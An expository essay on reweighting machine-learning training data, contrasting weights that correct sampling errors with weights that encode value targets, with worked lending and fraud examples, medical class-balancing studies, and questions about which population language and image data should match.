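# Reweighting Training Data: Correcting Errors or Imposing Values

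## Samples, populations and weights

Reweighting a dataset means counting some examples more than others. Pollsters do this when young people answer the phone less often than old people. Machine-learning developers do it when their training data contains few examples of some group, language or outcome. Sometimes they want the data to match a population that exists, and sometimes one that they would prefer the model to learn from.

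A lender has 1,000 loan applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and wants a model that predicts whether an applicant would repay. Its training data includes only 400 people from group A and 20 from group B, so group B makes up 20% of the applicants but under 5% of the data. Such gaps are common in lending because a lender can't observe repayment on loans it never made. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that lending models may therefore be trained only on people who got loans, even though the predictions apply to everyone who asks for one.

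If the lender gives each example from group A a weight of 2 and each example from group B a weight of 10, the weighted data has the same split as the applicants. Weights of 1.25 and 25 would instead give the two groups equal total weight.

| | Applicants | Training examples | Total with weights 2 and 10 | Total with weights 1.25 and 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 800 | 400 | 800 | 500 |
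| Group B | 200 | 20 | 200 | 500 |

The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but anyone with access to the application files can check the weights of 2 and 10. If a recount finds 300 applicants in group B, the weight of 10 should have been 15. A recount wouldn't change the weight of 25, because the lender chose it to make the groups count equally, however many people apply.

Reweighting can therefore correct an error about the world or set a goal for the model. The question is how to tell which of these a developer is doing, and how each affects the resulting model. This is harder for a model trained on text or pictures from the web than for a lender's model, because there is no file of applicants and it may be unclear whom to count.

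### What a model learns from weighted data

A distribution describes how common each kind of case is. "80% group A, 20% group B" is a simple one; a full distribution for the lender would also cover incomes, credit histories, repayment and every combination of these. A sample is the set of cases someone actually has. The target population is the real set of people, texts or other cases that the developer intends the model to make predictions about. For the lender, this is the 1,000 applicants. The selection probability is the chance that a given member of the target population ends up in the data. It is 400/800, or one half, in group A and 20/200, or one tenth, in group B. The weights of 2 and 10 are the reciprocals of these probabilities.

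In training, a loss function turns the gap between a prediction and the true outcome into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the average of those numbers small. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, distinguish two averages here. The expected error is the average loss over a whole distribution, which nobody can compute because nobody has the whole distribution. The empirical error is the average over the n examples in the sample:

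(1/n) × the sum over all examples i of loss(prediction i, outcome i)

Training minimises the empirical error as a stand-in for the expected error. This is reasonable if the sample comes from the distribution that the developer cares about, and the lender's doesn't. Weighted training changes one thing, which is to multiply each example's loss by its weight w before adding up:

(1/n) × the sum over all examples i of w(i) × loss(prediction i, outcome i)

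A weight of 10 has roughly the same effect as putting ten copies of the example into the data. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) proved that, with exactly the right weights, the weighted error equals on average the expected error in the true population, though the proof has conditions that real data may not meet. Only the ratio between the weights affects which model comes out best, since doubling every weight doubles every model's score. The lender's two schemes differ in this ratio, which is 1 to 5 in one and 1 to 20 in the other.

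Weights matter when a model can do better on one group only by doing worse on another. Suppose the lender must choose among three models with these average losses (the numbers are invented, and lower is better).

| Candidate | Loss on group A | Loss on group B | Average, no weights | Average, weights 2 and 10 | Average, weights 1.25 and 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | **0.114** | 0.160 | 0.250 |
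| Model 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.143 | **0.152** | 0.170 |
| Model 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.180 | **0.150** |

Each weighting leads the lender to a different model. Without weights, the 20 examples from group B barely affect the average loss over all 420, so the lender ends up with Model 1, which predicts poorly for group B. Model 2 has the lowest average loss over the 1,000 actual applicants, provided that the 20 people from group B in the data are like the other 180. Model 3 is best for a lender that wants the two groups to matter equally, but its predictions over all applicants are somewhat worse than Model 2's.

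The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. If 160 of the 200 applicants in group B would repay, group B's base rate is 80%. A model that outputs probabilities is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a share p turns out positive. If the lender's model is calibrated and gives 50 applicants a 0.9 probability of repaying, 45 of them should repay. Weights that change the base rate in the training data can affect calibration, because they can also change the probabilities that the model learns to give.

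### From surveys to machine learning

Survey statisticians worked out most of this long before anyone trained a model on web pages. Rao and Fuller's *Sample survey theory and methods* (2017) begins the modern history of the field with Kiaer, who in 1897 promoted the "representative method", in which the sample should mirror the population. One way to get such a sample is to give everybody the same chance of selection, and then the plain average of the sample can be used to estimate the population average. In 1934 Neyman dropped the requirement of equal chances, because a survey of a given precision can be smaller if it samples some parts of the population more heavily than others. The plain average is then biased, and the statistician has to correct for the imbalance.

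*A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) sets out the general method, which is to weight each observation in inverse proportion to its probability of inclusion in the sample. Narain had proposed the same estimator a year earlier. The lender's 2 and 10 are weights of this kind.

The recipe needs known probabilities, and surveys lose them as soon as people refuse to answer. Post-stratification gets around this by working backwards from population counts. The statistician sorts respondents into cells, such as women aged 30 to 45 with a degree, and scales each cell until its weighted size matches the number of such people in a census. According to Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, the purpose is "to correct for known differences between sample and population". If N(j) is the number of people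 in cell j of the population, and m(j) is the average answer among respondents in that cell, the estimate is

sum of N(j) × m(j), divided by the sum of N(j)

If 360 of the 400 group A borrowers in the lender's data repaid (90%), and 16 of the 20 from group B did (80%), the raw repayment rate is 376/420, or 89.5%. Post-stratification gives (800 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.8)/1,000, or 88%. The equal-groups weights give 85%, which is not an estimate of the share of these applicants who would repay.

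Gelman insists that a survey weight is not a trait of the respondent, even though it appears as a column in the data file. Seven CBS polls in the week before the 1988 US presidential election had identical designs and the same target population, yet the weighting factor for men relative to women ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 because the ratio of men to women differed between samples. His paper opens, "Survey weighting is a mess." He complains that real weights mix probability calculations with adjustments for nonresponse, and that nobody has codified how to build them. So even weights meant to match a real population involve judgement, though other people can check the result against that population.

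The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey illustrates the full procedure, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes in *Weighting*. Each participant's weight is the number of people in the population they represent. Statisticians start with one divided by the participant's probability of selection, adjust for people who declined the interview or medical examination, and then post-stratify to match Census Bureau totals. The survey deliberately oversamples some groups to get reliable figures for them. In 2015–2016, non-Hispanic black people made up 21.4% of the interview sample before weighting and 11.9% after. Weighting also lowered the estimated rate of hypertension among US adults from 35.9% to 32.1%. Among Hispanic adults, the rate fell from 33.4% to 23.1%, partly because the sample overrepresented Hispanic people over 60.

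The idea reached machine learning through simulation and econometrics. Kimura and Hino trace its use in simulation to importance sampling, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951. Importance sampling estimates an average over a distribution that is hard to sample from by drawing from an easier one and weighting each draw by its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. In 2000, Shimodaira applied this ratio to training for cases where the inputs at test time are distributed differently from those in training. In 2004, Zadrozny treated the training data as a biased selection from the population and weighted each example by the overall selection probability divided by the selection probability for that kind of case. For the lender, this gives weights of 0.42/0.5 = 0.84 in group A and 0.42/0.1 = 4.2 in group B, which is again a ratio of 1 to 5.

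Cortes and colleagues credit Heckman's 1979 work in econometrics on biased samples in regression. They also describe the simplest way to estimate a selection probability, which is to divide the number of times a kind of case appears in the labelled sample by its count in a full, unlabelled one. The lender did this with its 400 and 800. Few developers can do the same, and *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Vogel, Achab and colleagues, 2020) calls the case in which the exact ratio is known "unrealistic".

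Weighting is now standard in training large language models. Wu's survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists reweighting, along with data selection and augmentation, as one of the main families of methods for improving how these models use data. The goals it covers range from effectiveness and efficiency to fairness and trustworthiness. *DataFlex* (2026), which presents a framework for adjusting data during training, cites a formal result by Zhao and colleagues that selecting examples is reweighting with weights of 0 and 1, and that mixing data sources in chosen proportions is reweighting with one weight per source. By this definition, a developer who discards half of the web pages in a corpus, or decides how much of it should be program code, is also setting weights.

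### Accuracy corrections and value targets

The target distribution is the distribution a developer wants the weighted data to match, whether or not any real population has it. The lender's two schemes have target distributions of 80/20 and 50/50.

An accuracy correction is weighting meant to match a real target population, so facts about that population can show that the weights are wrong. The weights of 2 and 10 are an example. A value target is a target distribution or objective that someone chose because they consider it desirable, so facts about a population alone cannot refute it. The 50/50 split is a value target if the lender chose it in the belief that both groups deserve equal influence on the model. There can be excellent reasons for a value target, and an accuracy correction can be badly wrong, for instance if it relies on outdated counts.

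International surveys offer a close parallel to the lender's two schemes. Most countries in the European Social Survey have similar sample sizes but very different populations, so the survey's *Weighting* page supplies a population weight that makes each country count in proportion to its inhabitants. The AmericasBarometer, a survey of countries in the Americas, instead counts every country in every year equally. Its documentation, AmericasBarometer (2025), scales each sample to an "arbitrary size" of 1,500. LAPOP (2023), the group that runs the survey, reports 1,553 interviews in Grenada and 1,500 in the United States for the 2023 round, and after weighting each country counts as 1,500. No census could show equal weighting to be an error. It isn't obviously a value judgement either, since a researcher may simply want to study countries instead of people, and readers can't tell from the numbers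 alone which purpose the weights serve.

In machine learning, developers can often apply the equal split with one setting. The widely used Python library scikit-learn has a function, *sklearn.utils.class_weight.compute_class_weight*, with a "balanced" option. It sets each class's weight to the total number of examples divided by the number of classes times the size of that class. If the lender's groups were the classes, the weights would be 0.525 for group A and 10.5 for group B, the same 1 to 20 ratio as 1.25 and 25. The formula doesn't refer to a population, so a developer who turns the option on has picked a target distribution, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice.

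Some weights are meant only to make learning faster or more stable, not to correct inaccuracies or meet value targets. *VCORE* (2025) presents a method for training language models on written-out chains of reasoning. It weights the tokens (words and pieces of words) to get the largest drop in loss from a single training step. *DataFlex* describes a scheme by Sow and colleagues that gives larger weights to examples with higher loss, and reports that training converged better.

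Some weighting schemes are hybrids. Correct weights can make training unstable when a few examples have very large ones, so Shimodaira proposed raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, group B would make up about 10% of the lender's weighted data, up from 5% in the raw data but still short of the true 20%. Kimura and Hino describe this as accepting bias in return for robustness. The lender would still be adjusting its data toward its applicant population, but would deliberately make only part of the correction.

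Weights chosen to make training faster or more stable can unintentionally change what a model learns about groups. If most high-loss examples come from group B, a rule that gives such examples more weight raises group B's share of the training objective, and that share then depends on how hard the examples are to predict.

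## Why the same weights can state a fact or a goal

The lender's weights of 2 and 10 reflect the makeup of its applicant pool. Another lender might choose the same weights without counting applicants, because it thinks a bad prediction about someone in group B does five times as much harm as one about someone in group A. Both lenders would train the same model, and neither the code nor the data file would show which lender meant its weights as a claim about applicants.

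### One objective, two readings

Write p(z) for the share of the training data that consists of cases of kind z, w(z) for their weight, and loss(z) for the model's loss on them. The weighted average loss is

sum over all z of p(z) × w(z) × loss(z)

Let W be the average weight, which is the sum of p(z) × w(z), and define a new distribution

q(z) = p(z) × w(z) / W

The values of q add up to 1. Since p(z) × w(z) = W × q(z), the weighted average loss equals

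W × the sum over all z of q(z) × loss(z)

The weighted loss is the average loss in a population with distribution q, times a constant that doesn't affect which model is best. We call this the population reading of the weights.

One can also leave p unchanged and group the same product as p(z) × [w(z) × loss(z)]. In this "cost reading", the training objective is the average of a different loss over the original data, and that loss penalises some mistakes more heavily than others.

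The lender's Model 2 has an average loss of 0.14 on group A and 0.20 on group B. Under the population reading, its average loss over the 1,000 applicants is 0.152. Under the cost reading, there are still 420 people, but each loss in group A counts twice and each loss in group B counts ten times. This gives 0.362 per person, which is 0.152 times the average weight of 2.38.

Cortes and colleagues started from a known true distribution and derived the weights that recover it. Any set of positive weights also implies a distribution q that it would recover, whether or not anyone believes q is the true one. Cortes and colleagues mention "importance weighting or cost-sensitive learning" as uses of a weighted sample, and practitioners describe weights in both ways. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025), which covers emergency and critical-care data, describes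 class weights as changing the distribution that the training algorithm sees. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) mostly treat such weights as stating how much each kind of error matters. They add in a footnote that their weight of 99 on pneumonia cases could reflect the importance of catching the disease, an imbalance in the data, or both.

### A fraud detector with a weight of 99

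A bank has records of 10,000 card transactions, of which 100 are fraudulent. It gives each fraud a weight of 99, so that the two classes have equal total weight (9,900 each), and trains a model to output a score between 0 and 1.

Consider a set of transactions that look identical to the model, a share p of which are fraud. Suppose the bank uses log loss, a standard loss function equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gives all these transactions the score s, their average weighted loss is

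−w × p × ln(s) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − s)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best score:

s = w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)

In terms of odds, s/(1 − s) is w times p/(1 − p), so the weight multiplies the odds of fraud by 99.

| True probability of fraud | Best score with weight 99 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |

Whether 0.50 is the right score for a transaction in the second row depends on why the bank chose a weight of 99. Suppose its archive kept every legitimate transaction but lost 98 out of every 99 fraud files at random. Then half of the real transactions were fraudulent, so the weight is an accuracy correction and 0.50 is the true probability. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the rule for converting a correct probability at one base rate into the correct probability at another. Under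 this rule, moving from a base rate of 1% to one of 50% multiplies the odds by 99. The rule assumes that the mix of cases within each class stays the same.

Now suppose that the archive is complete and the true fraud rate is 1%, but the bank thinks that missing a fraud is 99 times as bad as blocking a legitimate payment. If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p and letting it through has an expected cost of 99p. Blocking is therefore better when p is above 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. The weighted model gives a score of 0.5 at this point, so a bank that blocks everything above 0.5 makes the same decisions as one that trains without weights and blocks everything above 0.01. Elkan's paper also has a theorem showing that multiplying the number of legitimate examples by t/(1 − t) makes a cutoff of 0.5 give the same decisions as a cutoff of t. For t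 = 0.01 the multiplier is 1/99, which has the same effect as giving each fraud a weight of 99.

Under the cost reading, the decisions are right, but the scores are wrong if read as probabilities. Among 1,000 transactions with a score of 0.84, the bank should expect 50 frauds, not 840. This is harmless if the bank uses the scores only to decide which transactions to block, but harmful if it also uses them to forecast losses or decide how many investigators to hire.

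A weight of 99 can also combine a factual correction with a goal. A bank whose real fraud rate is 5%, and which considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, would also arrive at this weight. Correcting the base rate from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5.2, and multiplying that by 19 gives 99.

| Real fraud rate | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Resulting weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
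| 50% | 1 | 99 |
| 5% | 19 | 99 |
| 1% | 99 | 99 |

The "balanced" setting in common software is therefore an odd way to express costs. If fraud fell to 0.1% of the records, the setting would raise the weight on fraud to 999, although a missed fraud would cost the bank no more than before.

In principle a bank can recover the probabilities by inverting the formula: p = s/(s + w × (1 − s)). But the formula describes a model that has minimised its objective perfectly. In *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, Goto (2026) found that real models can be far from this. Goto trained pairs of models, identical except for their weights, to predict which of 24 financial products customers of the bank Santander would add next. The weights were the usual ratio of negatives to positives, and ranged from 78 to over 8 million. Weighting cut the quality of the top seven suggestions from 0.808 to 0.117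 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some loss was expected, because products with different weights get different shifts, which changes their order. But the theoretical shift accounted for only 23% of the loss with boosted decision trees, against 98% with a neural network on the same data. Many of the tree model's scores had rounded to exactly 1.0, so inverting the formula could not restore their original order. Recalibrating each product's scores against held-out outcomes brought the result back to 0.784.

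### What balancing the classes does to medical predictions

Medical researchers face the same imbalance as the bank, because most diseases are rare among the people they test. Many apply class-imbalance correction, which usually means making the two outcomes equally common in the training data. They delete common cases (undersampling), duplicate rare ones (oversampling), or create artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE). Deleting or duplicating cases effectively reweights them. SMOTE also changes what the rare class looks like, because it adds artificial patients.

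In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested all three with logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios in which the outcome affected 30%, 10% or 1% of patients, with 2,000 training sets per scenario. They evaluated every model on 100,000 new cases with the original outcome rate. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount that must be added to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. It is zero when no adjustment is needed and negative when the model overestimates risk.

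| Share with the outcome | Median intercept after balancing | Value implied by the weighting formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −0.7 or lower | −0.85 |
| 10% | −2.1 or lower | −2.2 |
| 1% | −4.5 or lower | −4.6 |

The last column is the negative natural logarithm of the weight that would balance the classes, for example −ln 99 in the bottom row. Balancing does about as much damage as the algebra implies. Without it, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03.

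Balancing did not make the models better at ranking patients by risk, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without. One test used data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. With the default cutoff of 0.5, models trained on the original data caught only about 30% of the malignant tumours in the test set. Balancing raised this to around 70%, but so did leaving the data alone and lowering the cutoff to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training set. At cutoffs of 0.3 or more, treating patients according to the balanced models was worse than treating nobody, because so many women with benign tumours scored above the cutoff.

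In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested algorithms more flexible than logistic regression, comparing 30 combinations of algorithm and correction in 18 simulated scenarios. Models without a correction were at least as well calibrated as corrected ones in every scenario. Random forests, which average many decision trees, usually stayed well calibrated after oversampling, and balancing slightly improved how well random forests and support vector machines ranked cases by risk when the outcome was rare. But when the researchers predicted deaths among real intensive-care patients, even the oversampled random forest overestimated the risk. Recalibration removed the average error, though some models' predictions were still too extreme or too moderate.

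*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on real patients, using ten clinical datasets that covered 605,842 people. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Balancing worsened the median score by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method, and the median AUC fell slightly. In a dataset of 45,431 people, 4% of whom had undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling left the AUC of a boosted-tree model at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. For low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling improved the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. The researchers tried only equal class sizes, and they note that milder ratios might do less damage.

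Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that some resampling methods distort predicted probabilities much more than others. Across five public datasets, SMOTE increased the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies by only 0.009. On a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one, undersampling increased the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this largely to how few examples were left to train on. The standard formula for a changed base rate corrected the predictions after undersampling but not after SMOTE, as one would expect if SMOTE alters more than the base rate. Recalibrating on real outcomes worked for both.

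The evidence against routine balancing is strong where people need probabilities, but it has had little effect on the literature that promotes balancing methods. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies and found that none reported a measure of calibration.

All three groups of medical researchers tested their models at the original outcome rate. The balanced models would have been roughly calibrated in a population where half of the patients had the disease, but nobody thought such a population existed. Calling this balancing a "correction" is misleading, because a dataset in which 1% of patients have the disease contains no error if 1% of the target population has it.

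### Should costs go into the training at all?

Elkan advised training on the data as given and accounting for how serious each kind of error is only when making decisions. He argued that rebalancing has little effect on what the standard methods of the time learned, apart from the base rate. Autor and colleagues found a stronger reason in two experiments with neural networks, one on chest X-rays and one on a standard set of labelled images. For the X-rays, they counted pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily as others. They compared a network trained with this weight to one trained without it, whose predictions they adjusted afterwards. The second did better at every stage of training and in all five runs, even though they scored both networks by the weighted loss. They attribute this to the heavy weight pushing all the predictions towards pneumonia, after which telling the cases apart more finely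 reduces the loss by less. The two experiments don't establish a general rule, but they refute the idea that weighting errors by their seriousness during training must produce the model that scores best under those weights.

Philosophers of science had a version of this argument in the 1950s. Rudner (1953) claimed in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that value judgements are part of scientific method itself, and not just of choosing what to study. He reasoned that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

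Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the premise. Suppose a scientist has to decide whether to accept that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor may want to give it to a child and a vet to a monkey, and the vet can reasonably settle for weaker evidence, so no single verdict suits them both. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each weigh how bad a mistake would be.

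Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others. He conceded that the objection was weighty, that there was no satisfactory theory of how to assign the probabilities, and that textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation. Steele continues the dispute in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defending Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by generalising Rudner's assumption about the form in which they must communicate their results.

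Jeffrey's position implies that a developer should use weights only to correct inaccuracies, and should publish calibrated probabilities. One bank can then block payments with a predicted probability above 0.01 and another above 0.2, using the same model. A developer who trains with a cost weight of 99 has made the doctor's decision for the vet, who may not know it.

Rudner's argument is stronger when the system itself acts. A fraud detector that blocks payments needs a cutoff, and a developer who leaves it at 0.5 on an unweighted model has treated misses and false alarms as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. His point about probabilities also applies in practice, because a model of limited capacity can't estimate every probability well, as with the lender's three candidates. Somebody has to decide which errors to tolerate, and adjusting the cutoff later can't restore distinctions the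 model never learned. Still, where a model can output decent probabilities, Jeffrey's division of labour seems the better default, because users can see how bad each error is assumed to be and change that assumption without retraining the model.

### What would change the weights?

Since the numbers don't reveal a developer's purpose, the useful thing to ask is what evidence would make the developer change them.

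If the bank chose 99 because it believes that half of all transactions are fraudulent, a count can prove that belief wrong. Suppose auditors recover the lost files and find that 20% of transactions were fraudulent. The odds of fraud are then 1 to 4, and the weight should fall from 99 to about 25. A bank that refuses to change its weight after such an audit was not making an accuracy correction, even if it documented the weight as one. The count depends on whose transactions the bank should include, which can itself be a matter of choice.

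If 99 is a cost ratio, the audit has no bearing on it, but other facts do. Elkan gives illustrative figures for a card company. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the company $20, refusing a legitimate one loses it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. For a $1,000 payment, the wrong decision costs $1,020 if the payment is fraudulent and $40 if it is legitimate, a ratio of 25.5. The ratio stays below 50 however large the payment, so a company with these figures that cared only about money would have to give up its weight of 99. It might reply that it also cares about the harm fraud does to victims. Data on victims would help to establish how great that harm is, but no data could settle how many blocked payments are worth accepting to prevent it, and to that extent the weight is a value target.

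A developer may also have chosen 99 because training was unstable or the model ignored the rare class. The evidence for that choice comes from training runs. If a weight of 10 gave a better model on held-out data, the developer would switch without learning anything about fraud rates or changing their mind about costs. Even the size of the model can matter. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) derives weights for retraining the last layer of a neural network that depend on both the class shares and the model's size relative to its data.

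Some developers would change a weight in response to more than one kind of evidence. The bank with a 5% fraud rate and a cost ratio of 19 is an example, and it can record the two factors separately, as 5.2 and 19. If a later audit puts the fraud rate at 2%, the first factor drops to about 2 and the combined weight to about 38. The 19 changes only if the bank changes its view of what a missed fraud costs.

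## Choosing the population the data should match

Before an audit can correct the bank's weight of 99, somebody has to specify which transactions to count. The lender's task is easier because its population is the 1,000 people its model makes predictions about, and the lender has their files. Developers of language models and image generators often say that training data should match "the true distribution". That phrase is incomplete until they say which population they mean, and there are at least four candidates.

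| What the data should match | For pictures of doctors, this means |
| --- | --- |
| The texts or images that exist | The pictures of doctors on the web |
| The world they describe | The doctors working today |
| The people who will use the model | The doctors in the places where users live, in proportion to the number of users |
| A world that someone thinks desirable | The doctors there would be if, say, nobody faced unfair barriers to the profession |

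The first three populations are real, even if they are hard to count, so weights meant to match one of them are accuracy corrections. A desirable world is a target chosen according to values, even when researchers define it with a precise formula.

### Bias in the sample and bias in the world

Mitchell and colleagues draw a related distinction between two meanings of "biased data". Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training sample and "the world as it currently is", and can come from unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement. Societal bias consists of objectionable social structures, which even a representative and accurate dataset would record. Finding societal bias therefore requires comparing the world with an idea of how it should be.

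Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether an arrested person would commit a crime if released before trial. The training data records new arrests, not new crimes. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the data exaggerates that group's crime rate, which is statistical bias. A perfect measure of crime would remove this bias, but they argue that the data would still be biased in a normative sense, because crime rates reflect social conditions and choices about what to make a crime.

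Societal bias can also determine who is in the target population. Suppose the lender's staff discouraged people in group B from applying. The weights of 2 and 10 would still make the data match the 1,000 applicants, and recounting the application files would not reveal the people who stayed away.

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, describe a dispute from the 1880s that involved both kinds of complaint. American life insurers charged black customers the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and cited the 1870 census and other data showing that black Americans died younger. Campaigners objected that figures from a time so close to slavery couldn't represent the future. They also held that equal treatment was "a matter of right", whatever the death rates. Newer mortality data could have resolved the objection about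 the future, but not the one about rights.

### Websites, speakers and users

Even a developer who cares only about the world as it is has to choose which part of it the data should match. Languages are a good example. W3Techs (2026), which surveys websites, found that 49.5% of the websites whose language it could identify were in English on 10 September 2026, and 6.0% were in Spanish. The English share had barely changed from 49.2% in August 2025 (W3Techs, *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, 2026).

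Speakers are distributed very differently. *List of languages by total number of speakers* reproduces the 2026 estimates of Ethnologue, a reference work on the world's languages. English has 372 million first-language speakers and 1,493 million speakers in total. Spanish has 487 million first-language speakers and 561 million in total.

Suppose a developer has a collection of texts with the same ratio of Spanish to English as the web has sites.

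| What the mix should match | Spanish per unit of English | Weight of a Spanish text relative to an English one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Websites | 0.12 | 1 |
| All speakers | 0.38 | 3.1 |
| First-language speakers | 1.31 | 10.8 |

All three weights are accuracy corrections, but none is more accurate than the others until the developer specifies what the mix should match. Each also involves smaller choices. W3Techs counts a one-page site the same as a newspaper's entire archive, so a developer who wants to match the text on the web would need to count pages or words instead. Both speaker totals include people who speak both languages.

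A company could also match the data to the people who use its model. The World Economic Forum's *Is the Internet killing off the world's languages?* (2015) reported that native English speakers fell from more than 80% of internet users in 1996 to 27.3% in 2010, and that fewer than 0.1% of the 10 million most popular websites were in Hindi, which now has 611 million speakers according to Ethnologue. A company can count its model's users, but their number depends partly on how well the model works for them. If it writes poor Hindi, few Hindi speakers will use it, and weights that match the current users will keep Hindi rare in training. The company could instead match the people who would use a better model. It would have to estimate how many there are, but that estimate could still turn out to be wrong.

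A correct mix of languages doesn't guarantee a correct mix of countries. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested multilingual models with questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age. On average across models, 17.5% of responses gave the right local answer but added US norms that nobody had asked about. This doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the training mix, but a developer who counts only languages couldn't find out.

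### Women in pictures and women at work

The Economist's *Demographic skews in training data create algorithmic errors* (2021) examines two large public image archives, Google Open Images and ImageNet. Only 30–40% of the photos that recorded a person's sex were of women, and men were unusually likely to appear as skilled workers. The article distinguishes gaps that the archives exaggerate from gaps that exist in reality. Making the archives more representative would shrink only the gaps they exaggerate.

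Suppose that women make up 20% of the pictures of some occupation, 40% of the people who work in it and 50% of adults (the numbers are invented). To match the workforce, each picture of a woman must count 2.67 times as much as a picture of a man. To match the adult population, it must count 4 times as much. In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, raising the weight from 1 to 2.67 corrects a statistical bias. Raising it further to 4 makes the weighted pictures more equal than the workforce, which a developer might do because they consider the workforce itself unfair.

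An equal split can have a technical purpose too. The Economist notes that a facial-recognition system needs enough examples of every group to recognise its members, whereas a model that predicts which job applicants will succeed needs groups in roughly their real proportions. A developer who gives pictures of women a weight of 4 to improve recognition may have no view about who should work in the occupation.

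Women's share of an occupation differs between countries and decades, so labour statistics don't supply a single figure for the data to match. An illustrator of a book about the 1950s and the designer of a careers leaflet both want pictures that match the world, but they need different proportions of women.

### What writers leave out

Text can also misrepresent the world even when nobody is missing from the data, because people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

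For vehicle crashes, they could compare the text with official records.

| | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide, since the text isn't limited to American crashes or to one year. But to make the mentions match the records, each mention of a motorcycle crash would have to count about 2,700 times as much as a mention of a plane crash.

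Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons for the gap. Speakers leave out what listeners already know, so people mention that a man has one leg but seldom that he has two. Speakers also prefer interesting subjects. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone from that time in its knowledge base was.

Newer work has found the same problem in neural networks. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, overestimated how likely a sheep is to be black, and attributed this to the idiom "black sheep". Models trained on pictures as well as text did better on questions about visible properties. But pictures don't solve the problem if the captions also have gaps. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues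 (2026) studied LAION, a collection of about two billion web images with captions. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions describe where one thing is relative to another, while the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%. They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match captions to images. More data and larger models did not improve its handling of "left of" and "right of", or of "before" and "after". They also tested chatbots from 2024 or earlier, some of which handled spatial relations almost perfectly, so the results don't show that current systems share the weakness.

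Reweighting is a limited remedy here because it cannot supply facts that nobody wrote down. Kamath and colleagues instead changed the instructions given to people writing captions for 100 photographs. With the instructions used for COCO, a standard image collection, 2% of the captions said that something was absent and 2% described what came before or after the moment shown. When the instructions asked for this information, the shares rose to 52% and 44%.

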